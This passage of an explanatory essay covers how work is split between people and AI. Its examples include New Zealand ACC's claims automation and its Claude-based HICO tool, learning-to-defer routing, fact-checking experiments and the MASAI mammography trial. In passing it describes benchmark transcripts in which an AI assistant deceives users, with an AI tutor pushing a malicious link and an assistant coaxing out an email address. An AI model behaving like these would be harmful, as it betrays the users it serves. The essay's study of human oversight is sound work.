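| Pragmatism | New tools fit in with existing practices | Largely: doctors still use the same claim form |
| Context-sensitivity | Designers weigh the other principles differently in each setting | Yes: ACC did without dynamism |

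Their verdict on complementarity depends on a claim that people could not do the machine's part as accurately or as quickly. The evidence is good for speed but weaker for accuracy. ACC's *How we assess claims* defines a claim's score as the probability that a person assessing it would accept it. According to ACC's *Claims approval privacy impact assessment*, ACC also set the thresholds to give results similar to manual approval. A model that predicts staff decisions may well be faster and more consistent than staff, but agreement with them cannot show that it is more accurate. However, ACC built the model using the latest decision on each past claim, so the data included some later corrections.

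### How the system has fared

In its first year, the system accepted 1.18 million claims without a manual cover decision, according to ACC's 2019 review. The average wait for approval of a simple claim fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5, although far more people got an answer within an hour. ACC's *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience* reports that 92 per cent of general claims are approved automatically. The system still cannot decline a claim. ACC's *Third Quarterly Performance Report* (2026) reports that uncomplicated cover decisions took 0.88 days on average, within the one-day target.

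ACC staff still checked some of the machine's decisions. At a conference covered by eHealthNews.nz, a speaker named Walsh, whose team had worked with ACC, described the process as automated decision-making "without a human looking over the decision". That is accurate for the point at which a claim was accepted, but staff checked a sample afterwards. They also verified claims that had scored just above the threshold, a procedure set out in ACC's *Complete cover decision QA check*. An organisation can hardly know that part of a task is safe to leave unchecked until it has checked it for a while, and ACC expected to drop this second check once it was confident in the system.

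The answer also depends on how much of the work the machine does. Before the launch, ACC tested the acceptance model on past claims. With the threshold set to accept the 70 per cent of diagnoses that scored highest, ACC had later declined 132 of the 89,879 accepted, or 0.15 per cent. At 90 per cent, it had later declined 409 of 115,558, or 0.35 per cent. The additional 25,679 diagnoses accounted for 277 of the declines, a rate of about 1.1 per cent, which is about seven times the rate for the first 70 per cent. Most of these refusals followed new information and were not mistakes by the model. Even so, anyone who gives the machine more of the work should look at the added cases separately, because the easy cases keep the average decline rate low.

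### What people miss when they cannot see the machine's answers

The 2019 approach would bar people from interfering with the machine's part of the task, and perhaps from knowing its decisions. They would have nothing to monitor, but they could not catch the machine's errors.

When ACC staff audited the models before the launch, they found a few accepted claims in which no outside force had caused the injury, although the law requires one. The developers responded by adding words like "yawn" to the list of words that make acceptance less likely. After the launch, people reading claims also found that the models could not determine whether an accident was enough to explain an injury.

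The software that classified accidents reduced words to their stems and confused "bit" with "bite", so it recorded some people who had been hit by a bit of something as victims of animals. In 2019, ACC revised 31 of its 229 classification models, partly because the errors were distorting its estimates of whether injury prevention was worthwhile. Nobody lost cover because of the errors, but an error in one part of a task can be harmless to the claimant and still mislead others who use that part's output.

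One solution is to have people other than the assessors check the machine's decisions. Assessors can then concentrate on their own claims, while auditors read a sample of those the machine accepted. This is close to what ACC does. It protects the assessors' attention, but it gives the auditors the job Bainbridge warned about, a dull search for rare errors. ACC can tolerate that because a missed error usually costs it a small payment. A hospital could not rely on a weekly sample if a missed error might kill someone. It would need a better machine, or would have to give the machine a smaller part of the task.

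### When the list of strengths changes

The Fitts list assigned inductive reasoning to people, with a note that nobody had yet built a machine that could do it. ACC's models now generalise from past claims, which is a form of inductive reasoning. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues advise people to stick to what they do best, such as communication, symbolic reasoning, empathy and intuition, but this list is also becoming outdated.

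HICO, a newer tool at ACC, reads material that the 2018 system would have left to staff, including medical notes, correspondence and transcripts of conversations between clients and case managers. Bradley (2026) reports in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* that HICO uses Anthropic's language model Claude to look for people with minor injuries whose weekly payments might be suspended. ACC began trialling HICO in October 2025 and rolled it out in June 2026. Case managers and clinical advisers review the claims it flags, and staff make the decision.

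Unlike with the accept-only system, a mistake by HICO can cost a claimant their income. HICO is also much less reliable. The first version flagged roughly 80 per cent of claims in the trial, and staff found that it raised false alarms. ACC settled on a version that flagged about half. Clinical advisers recommended suspension in 23.5 per cent of cases with HICO, compared with about 15 per cent when staff selected the claims themselves. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) quotes Michael Frampton, an ACC executive, as saying that half of the 2,100 claims flagged since the rollout had led to no change. The other half led to increases, modifications or suspensions, but Frampton could not say how many of each.

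Nobody could safely ignore output like this, so HICO is an example of option (a), where the person has to answer the machine's question again. According to the 2019 argument, a tool that is wrong this often should at least keep staff alert. But during the trial, ACC told staff who referred a claim to ask the clinical adviser "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury". This invites the adviser to look for reasons to suspend, so even an adviser who reads the whole file could assess the claim unfairly.

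ACC listed over-reliance on HICO among the risks of a wider rollout, and that risk will grow if the tool improves. If nine flags in ten were correct, advisers would have good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and the tenth claimant would depend on them not acting on that expectation. HICO has flagged too few claims to explain much of the recent rise in suspension letters, which ACC now also sends for other reasons, such as expired medical certificates. According to Walton, ACC sent 68,147 of these letters between January and October 2026, compared with 17,310 in all of 2021.

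Designers can update a list of strengths as AI improves, but a machine's ability to do part of a task is only one reason to assign it that part. ACC's two systems differ at least as much in who bears the consequences of their errors as in what they can do.

### Why the rest of the work does not stay the same

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automation transforms the human work around it, an objection that even an up-to-date list would not meet. People have to adapt their skills and routines, they argue, and automation may remove one human weakness and create another. Dividing a task by strengths assumes instead that a designer can hand one part to a machine and leave the others unchanged. Dekker and Woods would replace the question of what people and machines should each do with "How do we make them get along together?"

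Something like this happened at ACC when it began using automatic rules to send specialist claims to the right teams. The rules sent a claim to the treatment-injury team if the doctor had ticked a particular box on the form. Many doctors ticked it by mistake, and the specialists had to sort out the extra claims. ACC responded by teaching large providers how to fill in the form and improving its systems. Nobody could have predicted this just by comparing human and machine strengths, because the problem began with doctors outside ACC, who were not part of the comparison.

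ACC had a larger problem with case management, the work of helping injured people recover. From December 2019, it replaced many individual case managers with teams that shared clients and divided the work into tasks. An automated tool assigned clients to teams. According to Finity's *External Review of Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025), the tool put claims in the wrong categories, and ACC was replacing it. An internal group concluded in 2022 that the task-based approach was fragmented and did not consistently meet clients' needs from start to finish.

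Finity also warned about dividing staff into teams by the complexity and length of claims. Clients could move back and forth between teams, and staff might neglect a claim approaching 12 months in the hope that the next team would deal with it. ACC has hired 250 more staff as part of a return to individual case managers.

This example only partly supports Dekker and Woods. Rehabilitation got worse for several reasons, including the pandemic and longer waits for treatment, and Finity does not blame the automatic cover decisions. The reorganisation also divided work among people as much as between people and machines. But the example shows how a client can recover slowly even when each person completes their assigned tasks, because nobody is responsible for the recovery as a whole.

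Dekker and Woods's critics reply that the question of who does what cannot be avoided. Lintern argued that researchers who abandon it cannot expect engineers to take them seriously, since somebody has to decide what the software will do before anyone can build it. *Function allocation in complex systems* proposes keeping allocation as an explicit stage early in design, but involving many stakeholders and revisiting the result. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a similar conclusion by Roth and colleagues, who see allocation as a way to explore trade-offs between alternative divisions. These critics still ask who should do what, but they no longer expect a list to settle it permanently.

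### Designing the job as well as the division

KOMPASS (Grote, Ryser and colleagues, 2000) is a method meant to put complementarity into practice. It has criteria for the whole work system, for each person's job and for the division between person and machine. Designers ask whether each person's job is a complete task, with planning and decisions of their own, or only what was left over. For the division between person and machine, they ask whether the person can follow what the process is doing, who has the authority to decide, and whether the division can change. When researchers extended the method to a system for delivering parts to an electricity-meter manufacturer, they concluded that a more flexible division offered the most room for improvement.

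An ACC assessor who investigates a claim and then decides it has a fairly complete task, unlike someone who only reads samples of accepted claims. KOMPASS and the 2019 approach differ, though, on whether people should be able to see how the machine does its part. The assessor never has to take over an automatic acceptance, so they have little need to follow how it was made. But a railway traffic controller who may have to step in during a disruption needs to know what the machine has been doing.

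For controllers like this, *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes many small AIs, called primitives, which people direct, instead of one large AI that they supervise. To find primitives, designers first interview or observe the people who do the work. They then break the work into goals, tasks and subtasks, and rate the smallest subtasks on whether they have a clear purpose, a process that people can follow, and a manageable size. If a subtask scores badly, they try the next level up. "Select the best rerouting strategy" fails because it combines too many judgements. Identifying the trains that a disruption will affect, at a given place and time, is a better candidate.

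The controller would then choose the strategy and use the primitives to carry it out, which should be more engaging than approving an AI's plan. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system. Their criteria concern whether people can understand a primitive, but a controller might understand the rule for finding affected trains and still not notice that a train is missing from the list. Someone would still have to check the list unless the primitive met the reliability condition of the 2019 approach.

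The dynamic half of that approach lets people and machines hand work back and forth, which also gives people practice at tasks they might otherwise forget. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues would allow this only where the two are about equally good. ACC's thresholds make a handover technically easy, but staffing it is harder. ACC receives 40,000 to 50,000 new claims a week, about 95 per cent of which are eligible for automatic acceptance. At a 90 per cent acceptance rate, staff decide roughly 4,000 to 5,000 of those eligible claims. If ACC lost confidence in the models and returned to 70 per cent, staff would get 11,000 to 14,000. The assessment team struggled at that level in 2018, when its members had only just stopped deciding routine claims by hand. To take the work back, ACC would need to keep enough trained people available and pay for capacity that automation was supposed to free.

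## Deciding which cases go to the person and which to the AI

ACC doesn't need to know how well its staff would decide a claim, because every claim the system does not accept goes to them. An organisation that can give any case to either the AI or a person needs to estimate how likely each is to get that case right.

### The routing rule

Suppose the insurer with 1,000 claims has no labels such as "routine" and "difficult", and has to route each claim individually. It would start by estimating how likely the AI and the assessor are to be right on each claim. For the AI, it could have the system rate its confidence, or run the same claim many times and count how often the answers agree. For the assessor, it would need past decisions on similar claims, along with the correct answers.

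The insurer then has to calibrate these estimates, or correct them to match actual results. If the AI is right on only 70 of every 100 claims where it reports 90 per cent confidence, the insurer should read "90 per cent" as 70 per cent. A common method, isotonic regression, corrects the whole scale this way while never giving a higher raw score a lower corrected one.

With both estimates calibrated, the insurer sends claim x to the person if

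P_person(x) − c ≥ P_AI(x)

Here P_person(x) and P_AI(x) are the chances that each would decide the claim correctly, and c is the smallest improvement in that chance that would justify using the person's time. If c is 0.10, the insurer will use 20 minutes of the assessor's time only if that raises the chance of a correct decision by at least ten percentage points. Suppose the assessor has an 85 per cent chance of deciding a claim correctly. If the AI's chance is 60 per cent, the claim goes to the assessor. If it is 80 per cent, the claim goes to the AI, although the assessor is more likely to be right. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) uses a similar method, adding a penalty for the use of each option to its errors.

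Many systems leave out the estimate for the person. They accept the AI's answer if its confidence is above a threshold and send the case to a person otherwise. To set the threshold, the insurer would try many values on past claims that the AI was not trained on, and keep the one that gave the best results. It should then measure accuracy on a further set of claims, because the chosen threshold will have done well partly by luck. A single threshold also works well only if people do better than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure, which is not always true.

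### Training the AI and the rule together

So far the insurer has taken its AI as given. In learning to defer, researchers train the AI and the routing rule together, so that the AI adapts to the person it works with. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use two functions. A classifier gives the AI's answer, and a rejector, r(x), equals 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the AI keeps it. Training tries to minimise

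L = average of [(1 − r(x)) × e_AI + r(x) × e_person]

where e_AI and e_person are 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The AI's mistakes count only on the cases it keeps. It can therefore do badly on cases the person handles well, if that helps it do better on the others.

A computer cannot easily minimise L directly, because L jumps whenever an answer changes from right to wrong. Mozannar and Sontag get around this by adding "defer" to the AI's list of possible answers. Training raises the correct answer's score on every case, and also raises the score for "defer" if the person got that case right. In use, the AI defers when "defer" has the highest score. They show that the best solution to this smoother problem also minimises L. That solution sends a case to the person when the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI, which is the insurer's rule with c set to zero. Even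 a perfectly trained AI may defer some cases because, as *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) points out, the expert will probably know things that the AI does not.

The method needs a large record of people's answers, and the simplest version doesn't limit how many cases it sends them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses scarce records by training the AI and the rule separately, and also covers several experts who can each take a limited number of cases. Such limits might have helped ACC's overloaded assessment team in 2018.

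Standard learning to defer also assumes that a person's accuracy on a given kind of case is fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. The paper's rejector depends on time as well as on the case, and is given a record of whether the person was right on earlier cases.

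The researchers tested this on image labelling with simulated people whose accuracy curves matched those of real annotators. With one simulated annotator, whose accuracy dropped sharply after 30 of 50 images, the new rule raised the system's accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent. The gain was similar when they replayed the real annotator's answers. There were also gains with a simulated radiologist, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

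A rule like this reacts to lower accuracy whatever the cause. If an assessor stopped trying, the system would send them fewer claims, and the team's accuracy might barely change. A manager who watched only the team's accuracy would have no reason to look into the assessor's work. The assessor could also struggle to win the work back, because the system learns how accurate they are only from the claims it sends them. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to the person just to gather this information.

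### A case where the threshold works

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used the simple threshold to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI checker searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or not. It repeated this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched the most common one. The checker was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Individual raters recruited online were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6 per cent of the time.

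The researchers gave the raters the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the checker 60.5 per cent, so accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the checker alone.

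They then tested nine ways of helping the raters by showing them parts of the checker's work. Only showing the checker's search results and quotations from its sources, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the checker's verdict was right, raters with this help scored 79.3 per cent, against 71.3 per cent without it. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0 against 61.5 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86 per cent when the checker was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. With evidence alone and a majority vote, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3 per cent.

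In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Routing was still more accurate than either the raters or the AI alone, at 90.3 per cent, but showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the checker's full work with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent, because the raters who saw the evidence worked after the unaided ones, and many could have taken part before. An organisation that chooses a threshold and a display while its staff are new should test both again once they have experience.

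### A harder test across nine sources

A team led by Jain later tested routing on a much wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The 1,886 items came from nine sources and included questions about long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, factual searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and over 420 online participants gave three to five answers per item. The researchers dropped one source from the routing tests because the AI got 98.3 per cent of it right. They used 40 per cent of the remaining 1,586 items to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and reported results on the other 952.

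On those 952 items, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the participants' majority vote was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best routing rules scored 69.3 per cent, which is about four more correct answers than the AI alone gave. The researchers estimate that a study of this size would detect a true effect that small only about one time in 20. The best rules also used participants' confidence, which is available only after they have answered, so an organisation using such a rule would pay for some human answers and then discard them.

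Routing could help only on the 8.9 per cent of items where the AI was wrong and people were right, so even a perfect rule would have got about 78 per cent of items right. That possible gain is the inherent part of complementarity potential, and routing achieved about a twentieth of it.

One reason confidence failed to find those items is that people usually did no better than the AI where it was unsure. The researchers selected the items with the lowest confidence from each source, and the 122 of these in the test set were hard for both. The AI was right on 37.7 per cent of them, and people, by majority vote, on 35.2 per cent. Jain and colleagues' raters, by contrast, were about 11 points better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

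The AI was also often confident when it was wrong. We can test a confidence measure by picking one right answer and one wrong answer at random and checking how often the right one has the higher confidence. A useless measure would score 50 per cent. On the three sets of deception transcripts, the best of 39 measures scored 52 per cent. Calibration cannot fix this, because an AI that was right on 69 per cent of items and reported 69 per cent confidence on every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help decide which cases to send to a person.

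Assigning cases by type of problem might work better than assigning them by confidence. In the factual searches, all 12 items that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only a single lookup, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The AI did better when a question required several linked facts. In one set of deception transcripts, people noticed an assistant coaxing an email address out of someone, while the AI detected suspicious links. A rule could send social manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI. But the researchers found these patterns by reading the results afterwards, and have not tested such a rule on new cases.

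### Showing two answers or handing over subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence items. In one, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the AI split each question into an average of about nine subtasks and attempted them all. Participants answered those where the AI's confidence was below 0.8, and the AI combined their answers with its own to produce a final answer. The results below are for individual participants on the 122 test items.

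| | All 122 items | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the AI's top two answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| With subtasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Participants who saw two answers clearly did better when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did about five points better, but that gain could be chance. They adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, which the researchers interpret as overreliance. Under a stricter test used by Jain and colleagues, people overrely if they do worse with help than without it when the AI is wrong, and these participants did not do worse. Still, a team needs people to catch the AI's mistakes, and the display did little to help them do that.

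Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that both kinds of help improved accuracy, but their detailed results show no overall gain from subtasks. The effect varied widely between tasks. By majority vote, subtasks raised accuracy from 45 to 55 per cent on factual searches, where participants could look up each missing fact separately. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent, but the AI answered almost every subtask itself and scored the same 62.5 per cent alone. On graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 50 to 8.3 per cent.

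When the deception items were split into subtasks, the final answers to all 17 were wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to trick a user into clicking a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this item into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so even the most careful participant could not have corrected the answer.

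Much stronger models than GPT-5-mini now exist. They should make fewer errors, so people would probably be right and the AI wrong on fewer than 8.9 per cent of these items. They might also divide questions more sensibly, or give confidence scores that are more useful for routing. Specialists might also catch errors that these non-expert participants missed.

### Measuring how people respond to the AI's prediction

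Learning-to-defer methods usually estimate a person's accuracy from their past decisions. But seeing the AI's prediction may change that accuracy, because the person may trust it too much or too little, or check less carefully. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measures the combined effect directly. V(x) is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, x, of the probability that it is true. If the AI is calibrated and decides alone, its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer automates the cases where this exceeds V(x) and gives the rest to people.

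This works only if people's accuracy depends solely on the probability they see, not on how the system presents it or which other cases it automates. The researchers tested that assumption in a two-stage fact-checking experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but participants could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents per correct answer and could also win $20.

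The AI alone would have been right on 73.3 per cent of the statements, and people who saw its predictions were right on 73.5 per cent, but people and the AI did better on different statements. When the AI put the probability at 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, people would have done better to follow the AI. The researchers used these results to predict how well five arrangements would work, then tested all five on new participants in September 2024.

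| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
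| People decide everything without a prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The method predicted the results well, although people working without predictions did slightly better than expected. This is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the arrangement in the first row. However, once the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high, showing people its prediction on the rest makes almost no difference. Where people must make every decision, the prediction is well worth showing, and giving it as one of three levels works as well as giving an exact figure.

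People put in less effort when they saw predictions, spending about 45 seconds on a statement instead of 48 and looking things up less often. Time fell by about seven seconds when the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true was above 75 per cent, and by four when it was below 25 per cent. In between, it fell by one second, which could be chance. Spending less effort is partly reasonable, since someone who learns that a statement is almost certainly true has little to gain from checking it. The recommended arrangement also gives the AI most of the cases where people's effort falls most.

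Lower effort did little damage in this experiment. It made people's own judgement noticeably worse only on statements that the AI rated as very likely false. The main problem was people's overconfidence in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting it would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1. These fact-checkers mostly erred by intervening too much, whatever went wrong in the recruiter experiment. Professionals may differ, as Agarwal and colleagues note that an earlier study of radiologists found distrust of the AI but not overconfidence. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also typically worked for less than an hour and were paid for accuracy, so salaried staff might let their effort fall further over several months.

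The August 2026 version also estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, by combining its predictions with the existing measurements of how people respond.

| | GPT-4o, as in the experiment | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything and see the prediction | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Share of cases that the best arrangement gives to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
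| Gain from the best arrangement over the AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

With Sol, the best arrangement would send people 139 of every 1,000 statements and get about four more right than the AI alone. At 45 seconds a statement, each additional correct answer would take about 26 minutes of human time, compared with about 15 minutes for GPT-4o. People are only slightly better than Sol on most of the cases they would receive, so even a small value of c in the routing rule would return many of those cases to the AI. Requiring people to decide everything would lower accuracy by 3.4 points, whereas with GPT-4o it raised accuracy slightly. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's. If they learned to trust Sol more, having them decide everything would lower accuracy by less, but they might check less.

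### Routing mammograms to one reader or two

In the Swedish mammography trial MASAI, the AI determined how many radiologists would read each examination but did not decide any cases itself. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden's programme. In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent went to a single reader. That is roughly 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, which fits the 44.2 per cent reduction in reading workload reported in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

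The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results, on interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
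| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The higher detection rate and sensitivity are statistically significant, but the 12 per cent fall in interval cancers is not, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes. The trial still showed that AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading on this measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 given in some articles come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants.

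This is strong evidence that a screening programme can find more cancers with far fewer readings, but it does not show how hard the radiologists worked on the readings they still did. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out that the software both routed the examinations and gave radiologists decision support. The trial compared this whole package with standard reading. Radiologists might have looked less carefully at examinations with low scores, with the software's support making up for the loss, or more carefully when they knew nobody else would read the examination. Either could produce the same detection rate. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether the team beat the AI.

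The single reader's effort matters because low scores do not rule out cancer. *Performance across different versions* analysed past screening examinations and found that the version of Transpara used in the trial gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read the other 12.9 per cent, with no second reader to catch a miss. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent. This would leave fewer cancers among the examinations with a single reader and give that reader even less reason to expect one.

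## Why people may work less hard on the tasks they keep

The divided team in the 1,000-claim example gets 920 claims right only if the assessor works as carefully on the 300 difficult claims as they would if they decided every claim alone. If the assessor puts in less effort, the team could lose most of its gain and still count as complementary.

### How far accuracy can fall

Suppose the assessor's accuracy on the difficult claims falls from 85 to 70 per cent. The team's total of correct decisions drops to 875, which is still 25 more than the 850 the assessor would get right alone, so the team passes the test. But wrong decisions on difficult claims have doubled, from 45 to 90.

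| Assessor's accuracy on difficult claims | Team total | Lead over the better member (850) | Share of complementarity potential realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 920 | 70 | 47% |
| 70% | 875 | 25 | 17% |
| 62% | 851 | 1 | under 1% |
| 60% | 845 | −5 | none |

To find the limit for any divided team, let s be the share of cases the AI decides, m its accuracy on those cases, p the person's accuracy on the rest, and B the accuracy of the better member working alone on everything. The team passes when s × m + (1 − s) × p is greater than B, or

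p > (B − s × m) / (1 − s)

For the insurer this is (0.85 − 0.7 × 0.95) / 0.3, or about 62 per cent.

If the AI is the better member, the team passes whenever the person decides the retained cases better than the AI would have. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 claims were routine and the accuracy rates stayed the same. The AI alone would get 915 right, so the assessor would only have to beat the AI's 60 per cent accuracy on the difficult claims. If the assessor's accuracy on those claims fell from 85 to 70 per cent, the team would make only 15 fewer correct decisions, compared with 45 under the original split. A decline in the person's performance is therefore harder to notice from the team's total when the AI does more of the work.

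B should also be measured when the person is working carefully. If the insurer retested the assessor alone after careless habits had set in, the assessor's total might fall below the AI's 845. The AI would then be the better member, and the team's lead would rise from 25 to 30 even though the team's work had not improved.

Accuracy can fall for reasons other than lower effort, such as tiredness or harder claims. Research on teams gives some idea of when lower effort is a likely cause.

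### When people loaf in teams

Karau and Williams set out the most influential theory of social loafing in a 1993 review. They argued that people work hard when they expect their effort to lead to something they value. Someone working alone only needs to believe that effort will improve the result and that the result will bring a reward. Someone in a team also needs to believe that their work affects the team's result and that this result matters to them personally, and they have less reason to try if they doubt either.

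In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) conclude from the review that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their contribution, when the task seems to have little value, when their partner performs well, and when team members' inputs are redundant. An earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey combined the last two conditions. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who found that the first made almost no errors checked less often over time, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

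A strict division of work removes the redundancy. Only the assessor decides the insurer's difficult claims, so any wrong decision the assessor makes is also the team's. The other three conditions may remain.

The assessor's AI partner performs well, getting 95 per cent of its claims right. Whether people's remaining work seems valuable depends on which tasks the designer leaves them. ACC's staff make every decision to refuse a claim, which matters a great deal to the claimant. Bainbridge's operators kept an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody had managed to automate, and they might reasonably have concluded that the important work was happening elsewhere.

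The insurer's records show who decided each claim, so the assessor's contribution is identifiable, but a manager may still be unable to evaluate it. The right answer to a difficult claim may take months to emerge, if it ever does. Even if the manager knew that the assessor was getting 70 per cent right, that might look like a respectable score because the claims are supposed to be hard. To notice the decline, the manager would need to know that the same assessor had once got 85 per cent right on similar claims.

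These conditions do not make loafing inevitable. Cymek and colleagues also describe two ways that working alongside others can increase effort. First, people often work harder on simple, well-practised tasks when others are present, and there is some evidence that a robot's presence has this effect too. This is unlikely to help an assessor whose simple claims have all gone to the AI. Second, people may compete with teammates when everyone can see who did what. This might help the assessor, but only if the comparison takes into account that the assessor's claims are harder.

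In *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue that psychologists came to see lost effort in groups as nearly inevitable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments. Strangers who share a dull task for an hour have little reason to care about each other or the result, but colleagues may care about both. In *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) extend Karau and Williams's model to cover gains in effort as well as losses. Both papers are about groups of people. An assessor might work harder to avoid letting down a colleague, but it is less clear that anyone would do so for a claims model.

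People may nevertheless feel more responsible when working with an AI than with another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a study of 302 people, set in a bank where loan processing had led to discrimination. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their own responsibility at an average of 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. This counts against the idea that people pass responsibility to a machine as readily as to a colleague. But the study compared AI teammates with human ones, so people with an AI might still feel less responsible than people working alone. It also measured how responsible people felt, and people can feel responsible for a task but still do it inattentively, as participants in Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment may have done.

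### Sharing an aim without sharing a task

People can feel that they are part of a team even when the work is strictly divided. Cymek and colleagues use a classification that Schmidtler and others developed for people and robots, which separates working near a machine from working toward the same goal. This table adds the claims examples for illustration.

| | What the person and the machine share | Example | Is loafing expected? |
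|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Working time and space | An assessor decides injury claims while software in the same office handles car claims | No, because they have no shared task |
| Cooperation | Also an overall aim, with strictly separate tasks | The AI decides routine injury claims and the assessor decides difficult ones | Likely, if nobody can attribute the outcome to one of them |
| Collaboration | Also the smaller goals along the way, so each depends on the other's actions | ACC's HICO flags a claim and an adviser assesses the same claim | Possible |

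The 1,000-claim team is a case of cooperation, so loafing can still occur under a strict allocation. The risk depends largely on how the insurer reports results. If it publishes one accuracy figure for the whole claims operation, that figure mostly reflects the AI's work, and the assessor's performance is hard to see. Reporting the difficult claims separately and holding the assessor responsible for them brings the arrangement closer to coexistence, even though the work is the same.

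### Three mistaken beliefs

Some people work less hard because they hold mistaken beliefs about the machine or about what happens to their own work afterwards. Three of these beliefs are easy to confuse because people could express any of them as "the system has it covered".

One belief is that the machine's part needs no checking. An assessor who believes this may still work hard on every difficult claim, so any extra errors would be among the 700 routine ones. If the AI's accuracy on those fell from 95 to 90 per cent, the team would get 35 more claims wrong, and the assessor would not notice. The belief is sometimes correct, and the approach of Zerilli, Knott and colleagues depends on it. It is dangerous when the machine never met their standard of reliability or no longer meets it.

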